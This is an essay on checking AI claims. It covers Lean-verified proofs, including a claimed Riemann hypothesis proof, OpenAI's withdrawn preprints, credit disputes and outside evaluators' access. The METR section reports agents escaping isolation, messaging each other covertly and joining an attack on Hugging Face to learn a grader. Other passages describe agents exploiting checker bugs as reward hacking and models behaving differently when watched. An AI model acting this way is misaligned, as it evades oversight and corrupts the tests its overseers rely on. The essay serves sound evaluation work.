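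According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew the three on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. By 9 October, OpenAI had also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements, according to the Chinese news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026). Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it reflects only the errors that people had found by then.

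About 45% of the manuscripts, but none of the three that were withdrawn, came with code that a computer can check. If a result passes such a check in full, it does not matter whether the model tried ten problems or 4,000, because a faulty proof has almost no chance of passing.

### How Lean checks a proof

The code was in Lean, a programming language for writing exact mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as the most popular such language among mathematicians.

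A small example shows what Lean does. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, consider the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. They give a deliberately faulty proof, which rewrites the expression as:

(x − 1)(x + 1)²

A hurried referee might let this pass. But multiplying it out gives x³ + x² − x − 1, which has two wrong signs, so Lean would reject the step. The correct version is:

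(x + 1)(x − 1)²

The first factor is not negative when x is at least −1, and a square is never negative, so the product is not negative. A Lean proof has to justify the factorisation, the sign of each factor and the rule about products. It can do so by citing theorems that Lean has already checked, most of which are in a shared library called Mathlib. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

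A small program called the kernel makes the final check. For every step, it confirms that the theorem or rule applies and gives exactly what the next step needs. This check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how plausible it looks. People can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry" in place of a step, or add an assumption, so anyone relying on a proof should list everything it assumes.

Formal proofs used to be extremely laborious. Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof took about 20 years of human work and ran to 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

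### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at infinitely many points. The hypothesis says that all of these points, except a well-understood set called the trivial zeros, lie on one line in the complex plane. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this would give the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

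On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a wider family of functions. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, released with a four-page note but no paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

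People claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong, so it was reasonable to doubt this proof too. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. He published them eight days before this proof's release, so nobody could have chosen them to suit it. The day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its library answered all four and certified the proof as correct. The table summarises the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

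| Question | Error it guards against | How the community checked |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the Riemann hypothesis? | Proving something easier | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Broken steps | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Quietly altered definitions | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
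| Is the proof valid? | A bug in Lean itself | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof |

The fourth question became more pressing during 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, which would be reward hacking at its most extreme. Breitner had never seen an agent try this without being asked. Mathematicians guard against it by running several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, because such checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner had also just built a checker with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem.

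*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check run on servers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel checked nearly 1.5 million declarations without an error. Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, so the model that helped find the proof also helped test it. But the kernels determined whether the proof passed, the scripts are public, and others reached the same result.

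On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof that Claude had helped shorten to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It proves the same statements. Rubinstein reported the next day that six kernels had accepted it after a five-hour run. The shorter version rewrites the original argument, so it is not an independent proof, but its correctness doesn't depend on the original.

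A second attempt was checked without Lean. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres, another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

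### A proof of which statement?

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. People still have to judge whether the statement matches what they mean, which is easy to get wrong. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. It looks right but is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

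That slip does no harm, because it makes the statement false and nobody could prove it. An error that makes the statement easier is more dangerous, because a proof of the wrong statement could pass the check. This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement is short and other people had written it before anyone had a proof. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of an important kind of algebraic structure. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine the meaning of the formal statement, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

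Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and it would be a mistake to assume that a result has been checked because it comes with Lean code.

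A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. When Bastounis and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate the faulty polynomial proof above into Lean, the model silently corrected the factorisation and returned a valid proof. The theorem was true, but the written proof was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found larger mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to these equations can blow up, meaning that a quantity in the flow becomes infinite in a finite time. To bound a certain function, one step in the paper assumes control over four extra derivatives of another function, while the matching Lean step assumes five and so proves less. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem,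 and they do not say that the paper is wrong. They argue that it still needs ordinary refereeing, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse one of its intermediate steps.

The Riemann proof has no paper, which avoids such mismatches but makes the proof very hard to understand. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked it last of three AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a guide for human readers. By 22 November the guide had 265 pages but still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove.

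### Who deserves the credit

A Lean file does not record where an idea came from, and mathematicians have repeatedly accused OpenAI of giving too little credit. In August 2026, the company announced ten results by its Astra model on problems that it said had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Some of the strongest objections appear in Howlett's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

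One result improved the best limit on how densely spheres can be packed in spaces with very many dimensions. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, says that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a coauthor, which the model presented as its own. Miller called the company's conduct deliberate and said it pointed to research misconduct. Another result answered a long-standing question about whether simpler groups can always approximate more complicated ones. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, so the field had been making progress.

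To its credit, OpenAI corrected its announcement. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a Cambridge mathematician who criticised the publicity, thought that the company's own mathematicians had done their best in the paper to credit earlier work. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both of the earlier group theory papers, called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary". A missing citation suggests that nobody searched the literature thoroughly enough, but it doesn't prove intent, because a model can reproduce an argument from its training without anyone at the company noticing.

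These cases differ from the Erdős problems, where the solutions were old. Here the theorem about groups was new, although the main ideas were not, which is also true of a lot of good human mathematics. The evidence supports the claim that Astra can combine published ideas into new proofs, but not the claim that it broke a ten-year deadlock.

The Navier-Stokes announcement led to a dispute with rivals. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted related results, obtained with Alpöge, a few hours earlier. Both projects used Lean. Tao (2026) wrote that Alpöge and Buckmaster had built on an approach developed by two other mathematicians, and that outside events had forced them to publish far earlier than planned. Buckmaster released a statement suggesting improper borrowing and attribution, according to InternetUA's *Авторки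 MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026). Checking both proofs cannot settle that dispute, though dated drafts and the full record of prompts might. Buckmaster did not dispute the AI's ability and called the result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", De Toffoli and Duede report in *After Math* (2026).

A group called the Human Mathematics Association also complained that publishing over 700 documents at once in October was a display of power, and it urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company welcomes scrutiny and corrects or withdraws papers when people find errors. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says it consulted an independent advisory group before the release and promises better citations in future.

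### How much the people contributed

"AI proved the Riemann hypothesis" doesn't specify how much expert help the model had. According to a Quanta report that Torres cites, the proof took Alpöge months of repeated, expert-guided work, while most of OpenAI's October results took a single prompt. The Riemann proof is the greater achievement, but the October results are better evidence of what a model can do without expert help.

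In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) argues that nobody can divide the credit between the people and the AI without the complete record of prompts and replies, including failed attempts. It would also help to know what the same people could have done without the AI. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor found new ways to multiply matrices, but two researchers later showed that a standard search method could also find some of them.

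Mossel goes further and says that a discovery by an AI is not scientifically valid unless its developer publishes the training code, the searchable training data, the model's weights and the full record of prompts. That standard would be excessive for a theorem, which is true or false regardless of how anyone found it. It is more reasonable for a claim about what a model did by itself, although the record of prompts would be most of the evidence needed. Searchable training data would mainly help to check whether a "new" proof was already in the data. This is hardly a concern for the Riemann hypothesis, because number theorists had been looking for a proof for 167 years. That history also makes it very unlikely that Alpöge, working alone, would have found one in a few months.

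### Other claims that people can check for themselves

Anthropic had an obvious interest in the Riemann claim, and its model helped with some of the checking. Mathematicians still accepted the proof within about a day because they had all of it and did not have to trust Anthropic. Checking it took hours of computing, whereas finding it had taken months. Checking such proofs can still require a large computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's earlier proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a bigger one.

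A few other AI results are much easier to check than to produce. If a model factors a large number, anyone can multiply the factors. If it finds a software flaw, anyone with the details can test it, though most of Claude Mythos's findings had to stay secret at first. A faster program is nearly as easy to check, by timing it against the old one and comparing their outputs. A forecast recorded before the event is also nearly as easy to check, although it takes many forecasts to rule out luck.

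A checked proof cannot settle most of the claims that matter for safety and policy. A time horizon, a 26% share of a laboratory's research and a novice's chance of growing a virus are all measurements, and their values depend on the tasks, graders and participants. A claim that a model cannot do something is even harder to verify, because no single output could prove it. Even in mathematics, a checked proof shows only that a model has succeeded once. Calculating how often it succeeds requires the number of attempts, and the figure of 4,000 comes from OpenAI alone.

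## How laboratories, evaluators and journalists handle such claims

Many claims about AI depend on figures that nobody outside the company can check, such as OpenAI's 4,000 problems. How long a claim takes to settle depends largely on who can examine the evidence. The table compares the main cases.

| Claim | Main rival explanation | Most informative check | Time to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
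| OPERA's neutrinos beat light | Timing fault | Remeasuring the fibre; muons crossing two detectors | 10 months |
| BICEP2 saw gravitational waves | Galactic dust | Maps at another frequency | About a year |
| The Θ+ pentaquark exists | Adjustable cuts and chance | Much larger samples | 3 years |
| A new particle at 750 GeV | Chance | More data | 8 months |
| CDF's W boson is too heavy | Unrecognised systematic error | Other experiments | Cause unknown after 4 years |
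| The muon's magnetism defies theory | Faulty prediction | New calculations | 24 years |
| AI abilities emerge suddenly | All-or-nothing scoring | Rescoring the same outputs | 1 year, in part |
| SWE-bench Verified scores measure coding ability | Leaked answers, faulty tests | Auditing the tasks | 18 months, in part |
| Claude Mythos finds serious flaws in bulk | False alarms | Repairs by the software's developers | 7 months |
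| Reasoning models cannot plan | Faulty puzzles, long answers | New tests under other conditions | Months, in part |
| GPT-5 solved ten open problems | Solutions already in print | An expert who knew the list | Days |
| Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis | Wrong statement or invalid proof | Independent proof checkers | 1 day |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research | Lenient self-ratings | Outside ratings of a random sample | Open |

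The two fastest cases needed no new measurements. Bloom only had to recognise that the papers GPT-5 had found were already published, and anyone with a large enough computer could run Alpöge's proof. The physicists needed at least eight months, because they had to collect new data or redo a difficult calculation. These are well-known cases, so the times are not averages, and they exclude errors that teams caught before publishing.

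If checking an AI claim took ten months, as OPERA's check did, the result might well describe a model that hardly anyone still used. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by December OpenAI's newest models were GPT-6.2.

### What laboratories disclose

System cards vary in how much readers can recalculate from them. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview included enough detail for readers to see that the striking Firefox result was narrow, but OpenAI published GPT-5.5's score on Expert-SWE without describing the tasks.

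A laboratory that announces successes should also publish how many problems it tried, how many runs each problem got and how it chose the results to announce. This takes almost no extra work, and it gave readers a success rate for OpenAI's 372 mathematical results as well as an impressive list.

Recording a forecast before the test also takes little effort. A company may not want competitors to read its forecast, but it can publish a hash of the document, as Anthropic did with its unpatched flaws, and release the text with the score. Outsiders would then know whether the result surprised the people who knew the model best.

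Transcripts, the full records of what an agent wrote and did, are the closest equivalent to a detector's raw data. They can contain trade secrets, test answers or private information, so a company often has good reasons not to publish them all. It could still publish a random sample and let outside evaluators read the rest. The sample has to be random because a few hand-picked transcripts can make almost any model look brilliant or dangerous.

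Companies also decide when to tell the public that something has gone wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had got out of their tests and into other organisations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits them for this but objects that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. That objection is slightly too strong. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected and contained the intrusion into its own systems five days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's testing. But explaining why the agents had done it required OpenAI's records.

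In September, independent researchers published evidence that agents with ordinary web-search tasks had been leaving each other messages on websites. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz infers that OpenAI had known about this before the Hugging Face attack, partly because one of the sites had been visited from OpenAI's internet addresses just before the activity stopped. The inference may be wrong in its details. Mowshowitz wants the law to require disclosure in such cases, which would remove the need to guess.

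### What METR established at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident also led to an unusually well-documented outside investigation. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

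METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's grader worked, whereas The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had reported that they wanted to steal test solutions. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are like this. Broken tasks had made scores on SWE-bench Verified too low, but here they also gave agents a reason to look for ways to cheat.

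METR's first visit illustrates the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way can show what an attack looked like but not how common each kind of behaviour was. In its drafts, METR pointed out the gaps. OpenAI invited the team back twice, and the final set had about 1,300 transcripts. METR then drew 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, and estimated that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. It revised its report substantially because of the larger set.

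METR could read what the agents had done in the attack, but some questions stayed open because it could not change the conditions and see whether they would do it again. About 95% of the agents were instances of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI said it had since deactivated and closed to its own researchers. The agreement also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. In July, METR had proposed that investigators should be able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, it spoke to nine researchers in some depth but could not run the models or search the training data.

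METR also had far more text than three people could read, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis and wrote over a thousand pages. The agents made mistakes that METR did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on Sol. METR saw no sign that Sol's analysis was dishonest but could not rule out dishonesty. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had allowed it, just as physicists would check a suspect clock against a different clock.

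OpenAI could redact any information that was not public. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let it publish 30 word for word. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no redaction had removed anything important to its conclusions. To its credit, it also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but an evaluator that works by invitation has a reason to be tactful even if it takes no money.

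### Access, independence and the right to publish

Most outside tests have been much more limited. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators who often get restricted access, little information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also allowed the European Commission to evaluate such models itself, demand access to them and fine companies that refuse. An evaluator with these powers could test a model without the company's invitation, but it would still need people who know what to ask for.

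Until recently, evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier in development. The proposed remedy is to embed evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this on 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

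Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI started pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares the letter's five conditions with the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

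| Condition in the letter | Transluce's six-week pilot |
|---|---|
| Independence: no ownership by the company, no other significant business with it, no payment that depends on the findings | No payment; OpenAI covers computing and approves the staff |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Four organisations take part |
| Public findings and evidence, with time-limited redactions only for critical interests such as security and privacy | OpenAI may request redactions of any non-public information; no publication of results on internal-only models; a board committee gets the full report |
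| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Not among the terms Transluce listed |
| Access equal to that of senior staff doing similar work | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; by Transluce's own account, not employee-level |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious gap, because an internal-only model was responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack. Transluce can report its findings about such a model to the committee, but not to the public. It can, however, publicly report what access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it. Apollo Research obtained a similar right to explain the limits of its work. These rights matter because readers who know what an evaluator could not see can judge how far to trust its findings.

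The terms for talking to staff caused more argument. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another term, under which Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

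OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed along with two other safety employees, called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise". Mowshowitz is more generous. He welcomes OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit credible outsiders but insists that the company has not kept the promise. His view seems right, since the terms are better than most evaluators had in January but worse than the ones Altman announced.

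More access can also compromise auditors' independence. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors need to talk to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless as none. But he warns that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Rotating the evaluators could reduce this risk, as could having their report reviewed by a second team that never enters the building. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every three months, which would make rotation even more useful.

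Money can create the same problem. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the laboratories. It would test models that the companies volunteer up to 30 days before release. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety work, objects that this puts the measurement inside the institutions being measured. He wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to publish a set of government tests, and federal agencies to require results on them before buying a system. Published tests would let anyone check the method, but they would leak into training data, as SWE-bench's did. A government could publish the method and sample tasks but keep the scored tasks secret.

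Evaluators have one common standard, AEF-1, which the letter cites and which METR, Transluce and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio have started to use. It covers the conditions under which evaluators work but not how to test a model, and Krywko reports that there is no standard for a rigorous audit. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. An audit that gave a company a certificate after covering only a few easy questions would have this effect.

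*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but much harder to justify for a disappointing score or a broken promise, where it protects only the company.

### What journalists can check

Reporters usually have even less access than evaluators, but they can tell readers where the evidence came from. Several did this well with METR's investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had restricted METR to a short period. Perrigo's *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (2026) opened with the free credits and the reliance on AI. Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper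 problem* (2026) treated the limits of the investigation as worse news than its findings.

Coverage of GPT-6 Astra was more mixed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that in a couple of years people might look back and date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and reason like a person, to about this time. He added, "I think it might be about this model." Live Science's headline, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, is much firmer than that remark. The article also reported that independent researchers attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation, not general intelligence. That would be a reason to ask how the scores were elicited, but it does not prove that Astra lacks general ability.

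Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* offers three questions that would have helped here: what is the claim, what did the test measure, and what evidence connects the two? Brockman's claim concerned general intelligence, while the tests measured performance on particular benchmarks. Without an agreed definition of AGI, nothing connects the benchmark results to the claim. A reporter could fairly have written that Astra had set records on named tests and that its maker's president thought history might remember it as the first AGI.

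According to InternetUA, a column in MIT Technology Review in September urged politicians and the public to be critical of dramatic claims by AI companies, which often become less convincing when specialists check them. The column also cited cybersecurity experts who attributed the hacking incidents more to OpenAI's neglect of basic security than to models acting on their own. It argued that terms such as "superintelligence" and "rogue models" credit software with a will of its own and distract from the companies' responsibility.

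The point about responsibility is good, since OpenAI ran the test and chose its safeguards. But poor security doesn't rule out capable agents. METR's evidence that hundreds of agents coordinated an attack holds whether or not better security would have stopped them. Two months after the column appeared, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed every check that specialists gave it. A reporter who had followed the rule that "these claims usually collapse" would have got that story wrong.

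The cases suggest a short list of questions to ask before publishing:

- Would a specialist describe the result in the same words? GPT-5's ten problems were open only on one website.
- What else could have produced it? For BICEP2 it was dust, and for SWE-bench Verified it was partly memory.
- How many tasks and attempts were there? The 750 GeV bump was one of many places where a fluke could have appeared.
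- Has anyone tested the claim with different tasks and software? OPERA's rerun used the same faulty clock.
- Would another reasonable way of scoring give the same picture? Many sudden abilities became gradual ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how METR counted cheating.
- Is the expectation sound? The muon's anomaly probably came from the prediction.
- Who chose the evidence, and what may they not publish? METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace relied on data that readers cannot see.
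- If the claim is that AI cannot do something, how hard did the testers try? One of Apple's puzzles had no solution at its larger sizes.

A reporter with only an hour could start by finding out how many attempts the result took and who has checked it without the company's help. If no one has, the reporter should say so near the top of the story.

### Where the comparison with physics fails

Physicists have no universal checklist either, but *How not to be fooled in physics*, in Symmetry, describes methods from different fields, and some transfer easily to AI evaluation. In a null test, physicists point a telescope at a blank wall, where it should detect nothing. An agent that does nothing should likewise score zero, so when one scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, it exposed a fault in the benchmark. In a jackknife test, physicists split their data into parts that should agree, such as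 Monday's and Tuesday's. Evaluators similarly compare a model's scores on older and newer tasks.

The comparison is weaker in other respects, beginning with prior expectations. Relativity justified odds of perhaps a million to one against OPERA's result, and no theory of AI justifies similar odds against a capability claim. Suppose a startling claim about a new model has a 10% chance of being true before testing, and that errors would produce a positive result one time in five if the claim were false. A positive result could then raise the probability to at most 36%, and a second from a fully independent test with the same error rate could raise it to 74%. Two such results would have raised the probability of faster-than-light neutrinos to at most about 1 in 40,000. Readers therefore have less reason to dismiss a surprising AI result than physicists had to dismiss OPERA's, though one test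 should seldom convince them.

A muon also has the same magnetism today as it had at Brookhaven in 2001, but a company can change or withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face attack, and then nobody can repeat the measurement. Companies could keep a frozen copy of any model they have made a major claim about, or that has caused a serious incident, and let evaluators run it under supervision.

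Models, unlike neutrinos, may behave differently when they are being observed. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model able to tell tests from real use could appear harmless in a test and act differently afterwards. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce changed only the identity of the person a model was supposedly talking to. The average effects were small, but models tended to answer supposed employees of AI laboratories more cautiously. Older models sometimes mentioned the person's identity in their written reasoning, but newer ones do not. Such changes in behaviour are a particular problem for embedded evaluators, whom a model might take for employees. These evaluators should therefore compare their tests with records of ordinary use.

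The Large Hadron Collider has several detectors that can check one another, and CERN had no product to sell when it let one neutrino experiment, ICARUS, contradict another, OPERA. An AI company, by contrast, often owns the only copy of a model, sells access to it, and decides who may test it and what they may publish. Letting several evaluators test the model can partly substitute for having several detectors, but only if each evaluator can choose its own tests and report disagreements.

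### Enough evidence to believe and enough to act

Delay can also be more harmful in AI than in physics. A five-sigma threshold makes sense for physicists because they lose little if they take two years to accept a real particle. But if an AI model really could help someone cause a disaster, waiting for that much evidence might be the worst choice.

Suppose there is a 5% probability that a model has a dangerous ability, and that the ability would cause a harm of 100 units. A precaution that would prevent the harm costs 2 units. The expected benefit is:

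0.05 × 100 = 5 units

The claim is probably false, but the precaution is worth taking if the chance that the claim is true is above 2 ÷ 100, or 2%. Across 100 claims like this, 95 of the precautions would be unnecessary. All 100 would cost 200 units, and the five necessary ones would prevent 500 units of harm.

The result depends on the estimates. If the precaution prevented only a third of the harm, its expected benefit would be about 1.7 units, less than its cost. A precaution that cost 10 units would be justified only if the probability were above 10%. People can also justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough harm, so whoever proposes one should publish the estimates and let others dispute them. Precautions that a company can reverse, such as releasing a model to fewer users at first, are easier to justify because a mistake does less damage.

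Testing first may be better still. Suppose a reliable test costs 0.5 units, and the company takes the precaution only if the test confirms the danger. The expected cost is 0.5 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.6 units, much less than the 2 units for taking the precaution immediately. But some of the harm may occur during the test. If that share is d, the expected cost rises by 0.05 × 100 × d, so testing first is cheaper only if d is below 28%. For a danger that could arrive within days, the company should take the precaution immediately and test afterwards.

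Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April, when outsiders could not yet check most of the flaws the model had found. The restriction was reasonable on the evidence then available, and journalists could report it as a justified precaution. But that evidence was too weak for them to report thousands of serious flaws as an established fact.

The same arithmetic applies to reassuring results. Suppose the estimated probability that a model has a dangerous ability is 10%, and the model then fails a test for it. If elicitation was so poor that the failure only halves the odds, the probability falls to about 5%, and the precaution costing 2 units is still worth taking. If elicitation was good enough that the failure divides the odds by 20, the probability falls to about 0.6%, and the company can reasonably drop the precaution.
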